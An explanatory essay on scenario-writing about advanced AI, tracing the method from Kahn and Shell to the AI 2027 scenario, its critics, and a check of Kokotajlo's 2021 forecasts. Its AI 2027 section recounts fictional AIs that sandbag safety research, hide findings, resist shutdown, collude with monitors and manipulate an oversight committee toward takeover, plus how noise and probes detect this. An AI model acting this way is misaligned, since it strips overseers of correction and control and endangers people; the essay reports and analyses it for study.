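# Scenario-writing as a method for exploring the future of advanced AI

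## What an AI scenario is and what it is for

A scenario is a detailed, internally consistent account of one way the future could unfold. Military analysts began writing scenarios in the 1950s to think about wars that had never happened. Oil companies began using them in the 1970s, and a growing number of researchers now write them about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In an AI scenario, the writer usually starts from the systems of the day, assumes that they improve in a particular way, and follows the consequences through companies, governments and economies to an end point some years later. Some writers attach a probability to the result, while others refuse to.

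Many of these accounts concern AI much stronger than today's, and they share a vocabulary. *Transformative AI* means AI whose effect on society would match or exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. *Superintelligence* means AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. A *takeoff* is a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply, usually because AI does much of the AI research: better systems do research faster, and faster research produces better systems. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* uses a fictional company whose own AI makes its research fifty times faster, so that a year of ordinary progress takes about a week. (The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group around Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI. It wrote the scenarios AI 2027 and AI 2040.)

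*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. It requires no malice, and greater intelligence does not cure it if the "orthogonality thesis" is right that a system of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. *Loss of control* means that humans can no longer reliably correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. Misalignment alone does not cause this, because people can switch off and retrain a faulty system as long as they notice the fault and the system cannot stop them. A takeoff makes both conditions harder to meet. The fictional company does not know whether its AI is aligned, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind, so the company must either risk losing control of the system or give up its lead. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects.

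### Scenarios, forecasts, simulations and fiction

Published definitions of "scenario" share a common vocabulary, despite decades of complaints by scholars of the future that nobody agrees on what the term means. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) searched the scenario-planning literature back to 1967 for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are", found 405 passages, and counted the words in the 77 that defined the term. The shared vocabulary describes a narrative set in the future and shaped by outside forces. The narrative is possible and internally consistent, and it belongs to a set of meaningfully different alternatives.

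The last condition fits AI badly, because some of the best-known AI scenarios are single narratives rather than parts of a set. *What 2026 Looks Like*, written by Kokotajlo in 2021, is one example, and it would be odd not to call it a scenario. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, notes that its single narrative sets it apart from the multi-branch sets of Shell and the UN's climate panel. Even in Spaniol and Rowland's count, which drew mainly on a tradition where planners always write several scenarios side by side, words about sets and differences made up only 21 per cent.

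To see how scenarios differ from similar methods, suppose that a leading AI company stops employing human researchers because its AI systems do the research better. A forecast about this is a claim that someone can later prove right or wrong, or score, such as "there is a 20 per cent chance that it happens before 2031" (an invented number). The forecaster may have excellent reasons, but the forecast does not need to include them.

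A simulation model works on quantities. The modeller might assume that AI progress runs at today's speed multiplied by some factor, let the factor rise as the AI improves, and repeat the calculation thousands of times with different guesses about how quickly it rises and how much computing power the company can buy. The result is a range of dates. The model can include a leak to the press or a nervous board of directors only if somebody finds a way to express it as a number.

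A scenario might begin in spring 2029, when a company's managers notice that experiments designed by its AI keep outperforming those designed by people. They make the human researchers supervisors, and within months the researchers can no longer follow the work. One of them resigns and talks to a newspaper. The government then asks for the company's safety records and discovers that the AI wrote them. Each step has to follow from the one before, and a reader can object to any of them.

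A novelist could take the same premise and write about the last human researcher in the building. The novelist's job is to write a good book, and giving the AI a face and a grudge may help. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) gives four reasons why fiction is a poor guide to the future of AI. Fiction writers need to entertain. They tend to put AI into robot bodies, which draws attention away from algorithms and networks. A narrow range of writers gets most of the attention, and nobody holds them to account for misleading the public about the future.

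In practice, the boundaries between scenarios, forecasts and fiction are blurred. In *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025), an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, Kokotajlo recalls a workshop where he and others wrote short AI futures under a time limit. Some participants produced dated timelines, and others wrote about a day in the life of a character in 2035. Kokotajlo wants a scenario to be a forecast as well, his best guess at what will happen, but he concedes that any exact scenario is very unlikely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole story has a chance of about 11 per cent. With twenty steps, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. A scenario can therefore consist of good guesses and still be almost certain to be wrong as a whole, which makes it much harder to score than a forecast.

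### From war planning to computing research

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American military research organisation, gave the method its name. According to one account relayed by Spaniol and Rowland, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested "scenario", a term Hollywood had replaced with "screenplay", and Kahn liked it because it stressed making a story over forecasting. Kahn was studying nuclear war, for which history offered very few cases. In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) proposed scenarios as "artificial 'case histories'" to make up for this shortage. He also thought that they force analysts to consider details they could skip in an abstract argument, and that working through even a few arbitrary cases teaches more than working through none. Both points apply to superintelligence, which has no case histories.

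Some critics told Kahn that scenarios could be so unrealistic that they were misleading. He replied that scenarios are not meant to predict, that nobody can be sure what the future rules out, and that an unrealistic scenario discredits only itself. This defence is almost too strong, because it is hard to see what result could ever count against the method.

Pierre Wack brought the method into business at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. Forecasters assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so their forecasts fail when a company most needs them. In the summer of 1981, for example, five prominent forecasters gave a median prediction of 2.1 per cent growth for the American economy in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 per cent. In *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*, Cornelius, Romani and Van de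 Putte (2005) still saw only limited success in long-range forecasting, despite far better computers.

Wack's first attempt, at Shell's French company, produced four scenarios by combining two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market. The scenarios were of little use because they only rearranged what managers already knew to be uncertain. He made progress by asking which parts of the future were already settled. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, he wrote, one knows that the flood will reach the towns downstream, and roughly on which day. His team studied the oil-producing countries one by one and found none with both ample reserves and the capacity to spend the revenue, so it expected producers to hold back supply and prices to jump. The team's 1972 scenarios placed the disruption in 1975, but it came in the autumn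 of 1973.

Shell's foresight has since become a business legend, but its scenarios had less influence inside the company than the legend suggests. By Wack's own account, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on them. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, write that Shell ignored its early scenarios, which a small group of planners in London had developed without involving enough top leaders. Wack concluded that a good document was not enough and that he had to change how managers saw the world.

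Paul Schoemaker explained the method to a wider business audience in *Scenario Planning*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 1995. He called it "a disciplined method for imagining possible futures" and recommended it as a guard against overconfidence and tunnel vision. His opening example is an American Secretary of War who offered to stand on the bridge of a battleship while an airman tried to bomb it. A few lines later, Schoemaker includes artificial intelligence among the developments he expected his readers to misjudge in the same way.

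Computer scientists took up scenario-writing late. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery for papers from January 2015 to January 2025 that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies. They kept 59 of the 555 records they found. An average of 2 a year appeared between 2015 and 2020, then 11 in 2022, 14 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. AI was the main subject of 21 papers, all but one of them from 2022 or later.

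The most common purpose, in 22 of the 59 papers, was to find out what users and other affected people need and value. Another 12 helped marginalised groups imagine technologies of their own, and ten aimed to anticipate threats. Most of this work has little to do with takeoff or loss of control. In all but three of the papers, people other than the authors helped write or judge the scenarios, whereas small teams of specialists write most of the well-known scenarios about advanced AI. The two kinds of work therefore differ more than readers might expect from their shared name.

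### Four ways of building a scenario

The simplest way to write a scenario is as a single narrative, working forward in time. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* (2025) this way, finishing one period before starting the next. At each step the writers ask what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already taken the actions that best serve its interests. Writing forward reveals consequences that nobody was looking for. When Kokotajlo worked through the early 2020s year by year, he realised that people would ask chatbots about their feelings, that companies might train the chatbots to give dull official answers, and that customers would then demand more personality. The drawback is that the scenario follows only one path, and readers cannot easily tell which parts the writer firmly believes and which the writer merely had to fill in.

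A second approach builds contrasting futures from *critical uncertainties*, factors that are both highly important and highly uncertain. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation concerned with existential risk from AI, gives a small example with two factors. The first is how soon artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) arrives, which could be in about 5 years, in about 20, or not in any period that matters for planning. The second is how hard it is to make AI safe, with an optimistic, an intermediate and a pessimistic value. Combining them gives nine scenarios. The combinations matter because a planner who generally prefers a late arrival may prefer an early one if safety turns out to be easy.

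The grid grows quickly as factors are added. Hua and Belfield, who studied European competition law under different AI futures, chose factors with 486 possible combinations and had to examine the factors more or less one at a time. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 factors, which combine into 15,116,544 scenarios, and reduced these to four using *morphological analysis*, which removes inconsistent combinations. A weakness is that they relied on expert forecasts to judge which values go together, so their four scenarios can be no better as predictions than those forecasts. The Centre for Future Generations also used morphological analysis, along with expert consultation, for the five futures described in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025).

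A writer can also start with a desired future and work back to the steps that would lead to it, which planners call *backcasting*. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes such a future, "a recommendation, not a prediction", in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Working backwards exposes missing steps. While drafting the scenario, the group wanted the two countries to agree on a pause, then noticed that a robust agreement would need verification technology that mostly did not exist. So it revised an earlier chapter to include an emergency programme to develop the technology.

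Convergence Analysis favours work on such "theories of victory", partly because planning for one outcome is simpler than planning to avoid many. It adds that the good outcome has to last. If the chance of existential catastrophe stays at 1 per cent a year, the chance of one within a century is about 63 per cent, so a plan that only keeps the yearly risk low eventually fails.

In the last approach, the writer hands part of the job to other people. In a *tabletop exercise*, players take the parts of governments, companies and sometimes AI systems, and their decisions determine the story. Players look for advantages that a lone author would overlook. In one war game run by Kokotajlo's team, somebody proposed using advanced AI to build lie detectors that work. This made treaties enforceable, because each side could question the other's leaders every day. The president in the game also used the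 lie detectors to test his subordinates' loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. The team had not considered either possibility before.

These approaches compete with other ways of exploring the future of AI. Avin's survey compares nine.

| Tool | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Free imagination, open to many authors | Drawn to extremes, little realism or accountability |
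| Study within one discipline | Depth of fact and argument | Poor predictions, expert disagreement can paralyse |
| Surveys | Snapshot of present beliefs, some biases cancel out | Hard to design, poor predictions |
| Interdisciplinary study | A view of the whole subject | Groupthink, trouble setting the scope |
| Evidence synthesis | Broad evidence, prepared for policymakers | Slow, and evidence dates quickly |
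| Extrapolating trends | Measurements few people dispute | Trends bend or break |
| Participatory workshops | Expert knowledge plus public legitimacy | Experts and public must give much time |
| Video games and interactive fiction | The audience can try alternatives | The faults of fiction, plus limits of budget and skill |
| Role-play | People with different interests explore together | Depends heavily on players and facilitators |

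Avin concluded that realistic role-play was getting too little attention, and the survey led directly to *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about AI futures. Avin also says that a table like this does not rank the tools, since they are used to answer different questions and the deeper ones tend to be narrower.

### The aims people claim for the method

The AI Futures Project complains on the AI 2027 website that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague", and its first aim for a scenario is to make them concrete. Its favourite example is the plan to "beat China" to advanced AI. The essayist Gwern asks what the winner would then do with a one-year lead: sabotage the Chinese programme, license the technology to Beijing, or just enjoy the economic growth? Anyone writing the scenario has to pick an answer. Kokotajlo also values the accountability, since critics can return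 to a written scenario when events go differently. He suspects that this is why so few people write one.

Concrete detail also helps expose contradictions, as with the missing verification technology. But the AI Futures Project acknowledges that writers may become more confident after telling a story in detail while remaining confused about the parts they glossed over, and that events that are easy to picture tend to seem more likely than they are.

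A related aim is *stress-testing*, which means checking how a plan would perform in different futures. The British government published five scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) so that policymakers could test their assumptions and make policies that work in all of them. The AI Futures Project tests one plan at a time by trying to write a plausible future in which the plan works. Legal liability for AI developers does badly on this test because the prospect of a lawsuit hardly affects the fictional company's decision when it has to choose between losing control of its system and losing its lead. The group grants that liability could still help with other dangers, such as criminals misusing AI, and that passing the test does not make a policy good.

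Stress-testing can easily become a formality. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of 24 large Australian companies that report on climate scenarios. Most gave little detail about how they had built the scenarios or how the results had affected strategy, and only some could cite a changed investment or business model.

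Convergence Analysis makes the most careful case for using scenarios to prepare for futures whose odds nobody can estimate reliably. It begins with the record of AI forecasting. In a large survey by Grace and colleagues, AI experts disagreed widely with one another and changed their answers with the wording of the question. Forecasters normally start from how often similar events have happened, but transformative AI has no precedent. By one analysis, the forecasting website Metaculus barely beat chance in a 2019 tournament on AI progress. A more favourable analysis of other AI questions still found them harder to forecast than most. Convergence Analysis cites a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions, on a scale where 0 is perfect and answering "50 per cent" every time scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute later had experts and skilled forecasters debate existential risk for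 months, and the two groups still did not converge on AI.

Convergence Analysis concludes from this that planners should look for strategies that work in several plausible futures. It presents scenario planning as a complement to forecasting because few strategies will work in every future, so someone must still judge which futures are more likely. Scenarios can at least show which questions are worth forecasting. The argument seems right, but it makes a stronger case that forecasts are weak than that scenarios are useful. It does not provide evidence that scenario planners make better decisions.

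A case at NASA gives modest support for writing scenarios that seem unlikely. In 2005 a team at the Johnson Space Center wrote scenarios in which private companies played a large part in spaceflight. Chermack and colleagues report that many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic and rejected the scenarios at a retreat in 2006. But the idea of working as an "integrator" of commercial and foreign partners survived and later shaped the centre's alliances. If the planners had written only about futures their leaders thought likely, they would have left out commercial spaceflight.

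The last aim is public debate. AI 2027 invited readers to argue with it and promised prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Barnett and colleagues value short narratives because people without technical training can use them to form a view of a complicated technology. They quote the scholar Cynthia Selin's warning that scenarios are "always selective and political", which is a reason to want many authors. Kokotajlo told Sun that the AI 2027 contest had drawn only about 15 entries, most of them poor.

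## AI 2027, a single future told month by month

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the AI race, from mid-2025 to the arrival of superintelligence. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, humans survive and a committee of ten to twenty people controls the world's most powerful AI. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read the scenario, including the American Vice President, JD Vance.

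Eli Lifland, a co-author, explains why they wrote the scenario in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Many people expected some kind of AI takeover, but he thought hardly anyone had worked through what it would look like. He also wanted to reach a wide audience, and he thinks a story feels more real to readers than an abstract argument and that they are more likely to finish it.

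### How the authors wrote it

Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI safety advocacy group, joined in the middle of that year, and Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard, worked on chips and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

The authors worked forward one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and began again. They say they were not aiming for any particular ending. When the story reached 2027 and became strange, they stopped to run war games. Kokotajlo says in *forecasts vs. fiction* that they considered turning one of these games into the scenario, but instead wrote their own story and borrowed ideas from the games. More than 100 people commented on a draft in December 2024.

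The project gives two accounts of these inputs. The main page of *AI 2027* cites about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and in technical work. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page cites "more than a dozen" exercises with hundreds of people, and hundreds of reviewers, and says the group has run the exercise over 30 times in all. The figures may come from different dates or count different things, but neither page explains the difference.

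Five research supplements accompany the story. They cover computing power, the date at which AI can do all of a top engineer's coding ("timelines"), the speed of progress after that ("takeoff"), the goals that AI systems might develop, and security against theft. Lifland told AXRP that the computing power forecast largely preceded the story, with Dean doing much of the work early. For the AI's goals, the authors also started with the forecast, listing several hypotheses and putting the likeliest into the story. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later. They influenced the spacing of some milestones, but they mostly explain reasoning that the authors had already used.

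The authors made few changes after that because moving the takeoff by a year would have meant rewriting much of the story. Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027 when the writing began and 2028 when the scenario came out. According to the notes to *AI 2027*, the authors' medians ranged from 2028 to 2035, and 2027 was closer to the year they thought most likely. Many readers missed this, and the group moved the explanation to the front page in November 2025. Critics have found flaws in the timelines model. These weaken the case for the date, but they matter less for the rest of the story, which the authors did not calculate from the model.

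"Best guess" also means different things in different parts of the text. On the big questions, such as whether the AI is misaligned and how far the government gets involved, the authors wrote down what they thought most likely. They then had to fill in details they knew were improbable. Lifland recalls giving the AI's specific goals a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. For politics they had even less to go on. In an early draft, SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, became law, but in reality it did not. For the 2028 presidential election, they picked Vance after asking people in Washington and finding that nobody knew who would win.

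Choosing the most likely event at every step also has the drawback of producing a future with no surprises. Suppose a shocking event has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. A writer who picks the most likely outcome every month will always leave it out, even though it has about a 52 per cent chance of happening at least once in two years. Lifland thinks AI 2027 should probably have included more wild events, but he knew critics would seize on each one.

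### How each AI speeds up the next

OpenBrain's strategy is to build AI that is good at AI research. The authors measure the result with a multiplier. If it stands at 1.5, the company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. These are the main steps in *AI 2027*:

| Date in the story | Model | Multiplier | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Solves well-specified coding problems, fails at long tasks |
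| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Runs experiments almost as well as top human experts |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Codes better than the best human engineers, and much faster |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 10 | Leaves most of the company's human researchers with nothing useful to add |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Beats any human at AI research |

The multiplier is low for such a large workforce. In March 2027, OpenBrain's 200,000 copies of Agent-3 match 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed, yet algorithms improve only four times faster, because the company still has to run experiments on a limited number of chips. The multiplier also excludes growth in computing power, which accounts for about half of AI progress and continues at its usual pace. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress about five times faster. Progress this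 fast also can't last. If human researchers would have run out of improvements after five to ten years, AI systems working a hundred times faster would run out after 18 to 37 days. The authors think that progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than they describe.

One of the two technical advances behind Agent-3 is a training loop called iterated distillation and amplification. The developers run a model for longer on a task, or run many copies and keep the best answers, which takes more computing power but produces better work. They then train a new model to produce work of that quality with less computing power, and repeat the process with that model. This already worked for the board game Go and for mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. In the story, it begins to work for tasks that require judgement, because the models have become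 good enough to grade the results.

The other advance is "neuralese". A model that reasons in text has to put its thoughts into words, and each word or piece of a word carries only about 17 bits of information. Agent-3 instead feeds its internal numbers, which could carry over a thousand times more, straight back into itself, so people can no longer follow its reasoning by reading it. The switch to neuralese is a guess, and AI 2027 concedes that if the AI systems that automate research still think mostly in honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic".

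China starts with about 12 per cent of the world's computing power for AI and merges its best researchers into one project, led by a company called DeepCent. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. AI 2027 describes the theft in detail: the spies use an insider's credentials to get into about 25 servers, copy about 4 per cent of the file from each, and finish in less than two hours. The theft keeps China close behind, so from then on anyone at OpenBrain who proposes slowing down has to explain why China will not take the lead.

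Meanwhile the models are drifting away from what their developers intended. OpenBrain has a written specification of how its AI should behave, but training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks and can punish only the lies that somebody catches. Agent-3 learns to look good to its supervisors but does not plot against them. After much more of this training, Agent-4 wants to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. Because it knows that the company wants something else, it does poor work on the safety research that might expose it, and it plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4.

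Agent-3, which OpenBrain uses as a monitor, notices that copies of Agent-4 get better at some safety research when the company adds random noise to them, as if they had been doing it badly on purpose. Probes that look for particular thoughts inside the network also keep detecting deception and takeover, but probes give false alarms, and the evidence is not conclusive. The safety team writes a memo, and in October somebody leaks it to the *New York Times*. The government then sets up an Oversight Committee that includes the company's leaders. The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind.

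### The race ending and the slowdown ending

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 around the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. By November 2027, the AI systems that monitor Agent-5 are either obsolete or colluding with it.

In AI 2027, humans lose control without a rebellion or an escape. Lifland told the AXRP podcast that Agent-4 stays in its data centre because outside it would have few chips and might cause alarm, while inside it can win over first the company and then the government. Agent-5 does this through ordinary office politics and lobbying. It gives the committee reassuring evidence and makes sure alarming evidence never appears. AI 2027 deliberately avoids assuming that a superintelligence can talk anyone into anything, and the authors think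 the plot would still work if Agent-5 were no more persuasive than a typical lobbyist.

People could probably still switch Agent-5 off in December 2027, which is, according to the story, the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control. By mid-2028 they still approve the major decisions, but they almost always accept what Agent-5 recommends. Robot factories spread under its direction. In 2029, America and China agree to replace their rival AI systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which they believe will serve both countries. But both old systems are misaligned, and Consensus-1 is a compromise between their goals. In a single paragraph set in mid-2030, it releases biological weapons in major cities and sends drones after the survivors.

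The authors are more confident in the race ending's loss of control than in its extinction of humanity. Lifland places the point of no return in late 2027 and thinks that a misaligned AI in that strong a position would lose little by waiting. But keeping people alive would take very little of such an AI's resources, and he puts the chance that misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50 per cent. He says that many of the authors were close to 50 per cent when they wrote the scenario.

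The slowdown ending of "AI 2027" was written afterwards to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. Here the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, so the other ending would follow if two members switched their votes. OpenBrain cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share and brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question the copies separately and get contradictory answers. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down after discovering that it has largely worked out how to understand the inside of an AI system and has been hiding this.

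Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English. This makes it less capable, with a multiplier of 20 compared with Agent-4's 70. It is still misaligned, but researchers can read any plotting in its reasoning. They try different training methods and read its reasoning to see which parts of the specification it has absorbed. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned. Safer-2 helps to oversee the less readable Safer-3, which designs the superintelligent Safer-4 by April. Meanwhile, to protect OpenBrain's lead, the President forces five American rivals to sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world total from 20 to 50 per cent.

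Even in the hopeful ending, the AI Futures Project does not claim that humans are safely in control at this point. AI systems have written most of the tests that Safer-4 passes, and if the tests are wrong, the researchers will find out too late. The story assumes that the alignment work succeeds. China's superintelligence, however, is misaligned and secretly betrays the Chinese government to Safer-4 in return for a share of the resources in space. Around 2030, AI systems on both sides help bring down the Communist Party in a bloodless coup.

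In America, the humans on the Oversight Committee command the AI systems that run the army and much of the economy. They might hand this power to Congress and eventually to the public, or keep it indefinitely. AI 2027 gives reasons for both outcomes and leaves open which one happens.

They also say that the slowdown ending is not a plan they recommend. Lifland says they tried to write a version in which the world could survive even if solving alignment took much longer than a few months, but they could not make the politics believable. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation long pessimistic about AI, praises the scenario but calls the race ending the only realistic path and says the slowdown depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". Lifland and his co-authors would not go that far, but they agree that their good ending needs luck.

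Both endings also depend on one company having a clear lead, since a single committee could not make the decision if several companies were level. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes this premise by giving OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind, because several real companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026.

### A workshop for practising the skill

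Few people can spend a year on a scenario. Lifland helped run a workshop that gives participants some practice in much less time. Each person writes a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence. They then form groups of three to read, discuss and revise one another's work.

The discussion centers on when each participant would expect superintelligence if they saw one person's scenario come true up to a given stage. In an invented example, Anna expects superintelligence in 2040 and Ben expects it in 2030. In the second stage of Ben's scenario, AI takes over all coding in 2028. If seeing this happen would move Anna's date to 2031, she accepts most of Ben's reasoning and doubts only that AI will master coding so soon. If she would still say 2040, she disagrees with him about what automated coding would lead to. Participants answer similar questions about the chance that humanity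 loses power and the chance of a good future.

Nearly all of the 23 people who returned a feedback form thought the workshop was a good use of their time, though they generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. Lifland thought the workshop mainly got people to do something they had already been meaning to do. A student group later replaced the questions about each other's scenarios with forecasts of scores on seven AI benchmarks, then decided that about three benchmarks would have been enough. None of this shows whether the participants became better forecasters.

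Kokotajlo describes a simpler version in *forecasts vs. fiction*. Everybody writes for three hours, and the organisers tape the scenarios to a wall, with the fastest futures at one end and the slowest at the other. Any two writers can then look for the date when their stories diverge.

### Science fiction or advocacy?

Kokotajlo rejects the charge that *AI 2027* is just science fiction. He says most fiction sets out to entertain or to prove a point, while he and his co-authors were trying to guess what would happen. Alexander made the prose entertaining, but the events came from the forecasts. This defence works best for the early part of the story, which extends measured trends in computing power and benchmark scores. From late 2027, *AI 2027* invents strategies for systems cleverer than its writers, which it compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It warns readers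 at that point, and also earlier, at the end of 2026, where the trends become less reliable. But the storytelling is just as vivid where the evidence is thin, so a reader who skips the warnings will not notice the change.

A more serious charge is that the scenario is advocacy. According to Jasmine Sun, who interviewed Kokotajlo, the critics Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang argue that it hides how much influence people still have and uses the authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable. Ben Recht, another critic, thinks such forecasts pass off advocacy as empirical work. The authors reply in a note to *AI 2027* that some people mix prediction with recommendation, hoping to make a prophecy come true, but they "emphatically are not doing this".

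The way they worked mostly supports them. They wrote the bad ending before the good one, and when they could not make a safer ending believable, they left it out. They also offer $100 for finding an error and at least $250 for changing their minds on an important forecast. But they did want to alarm people, or at least get their attention, and the title helped. Lifland admits that the title made many readers fix on 2027, more than they had expected.

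Kokotajlo worries more that AI companies might use the scenario to raise money, or cite the Chinese rival it depicts as a reason to cut corners on safety. But he says they would find other excuses without it, and that the public needs to know where AI is heading. He is less worried that AI systems might learn to seize power from such stories in their training data. He says a developer whose system is that fragile should not trust it even after removing the stories.

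At least one critic, Lunt, responded in the form the authors wanted, with a rival set of predictions. *My AI Predictions for 2027* calls the authors' predictions "way off".

### The objection that AI is a normal technology

The objections so far concern how *AI 2027* tells its story, but a deeper one concerns its premises. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published the same month, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually as people found uses for them and reorganised their work. The paper presents this comparison as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat the technology. If the comparison is right, slow adoption by customers, regulations and a shortage of real-world experience would limit the effects of OpenBrain's models, however clever they were, and the events of 2027 would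 take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not rule out superintelligence. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an account of a debate between Lifland and Kapoor, explains that they reject a fast takeoff in the next few years. They also see no need to imagine a world further ahead than the one they describe. Their position challenges the method of *AI 2027* as well as its plot, because it implies that a careful writer should stop well before the events that make *AI 2027* interesting.

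The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will overcome the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor rely on in their argument. Its evidence is mainly the group's own timelines and takeoff forecasts. The reply summarizes the disagreement fairly, but it will not persuade anyone who already doubts those forecasts.

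The two sides made more progress by writing together. In July 2025, some of them spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. In November they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. Nicholas Carlini drafted it after talking to both sides. Its central idea is "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans. The *AI 2027* side accepts that AI will be a normal technology until roughly when strong AGI arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if it arrives and comes into use within the next decade, things will not be normal at all.

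They also agree on much policy. Both sides say that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems should not control critical infrastructure or government decisions. They want independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. Both think rapid AI progress inside a company would be dangerous if it were kept secret, as it is at OpenBrain for much of 2027. A reader can therefore reject the scenario's dates and still accept several of its warnings.

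The remaining disagreement is about the step from automated AI research to AI that outperforms people at everything. Kapoor and Narayanan think that no company can build strong AGI in the laboratory, because the system would have to learn from long use in the real world, which limits how fast it can develop. *AI 2027* holds that enough automated research will get around this. Asterisk also quotes Kapoor and Narayanan admitting that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI starts to improve itself. The two sides are now working on measurements that could show early on which future is arriving. Benchmark scores will not settle the question, because both sides expected AI to master most existing benchmarks within a few years.

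## How the narratives of 2021 and 2025 compare with events

Enough time has passed to compare two of Kokotajlo's scenarios with what happened: a 2021 essay about the years up to 2026, and *AI 2027*, which has been public for twenty months.

### The 2021 essay

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) came out of a workshop on short AI futures, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wrote it year by year, in order, and expected events to diverge from the story quickly. He wrote that anyone who later wanted to criticize him for this should produce their own story from 2021 that was just as detailed and more accurate.

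Collier (2026) went through the essay with him in the interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, which is the source for most of the outcomes below.

| Year in the essay | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Training a top model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and revenue covers this within about a year | Roughly right: OpenAI's revenue passed $2 billion a year by the end of 2023 |
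| 2024 | America and China fight over chips, with export controls | Right, but the controls came in late 2022 |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | Wrong: the shortage got worse |
| 2024 onwards | AI propaganda spreads through politics | No visible wave |
| 2025 | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts | An AI called Cicero did so in 2022, with a caveat |
| 2025 | Developers care less about bigger models and more about letting them work longer before answering | Right |
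| 2026 | AI assistants finally work for serious tasks | Right |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly | Too low: more than a billion do |
| 2026 | The internet splits into separate territories for rival political camps | Wrong |

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander names export controls, Diplomacy and propaganda as three misses in Kokotajlo's 2021 narrative. Kokotajlo foresaw the first two but dated them too late. Diplomacy is a game of negotiation and betrayal, and the people who played it against Cicero did not know their opponent was an AI. Kokotajlo told Collier that if they had known, they might have talked it into giving up its pieces. He was right that companies would build assistants, but he expected them to do it by training chatbots on games, and they used mathematics, coding and web research instead.

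The prediction about propaganda is the more serious miss, because much of the essay depends on it. In 2021 Kokotajlo thought many technology companies were steering political debate through moderation, and he assumed they would soon use AI to do it better. He says this became unfashionable and they mostly stopped. He thinks he was probably wrong, but he does not rule out that the effect of AI propaganda is large and hidden, since bot farm operators do not publish their results.

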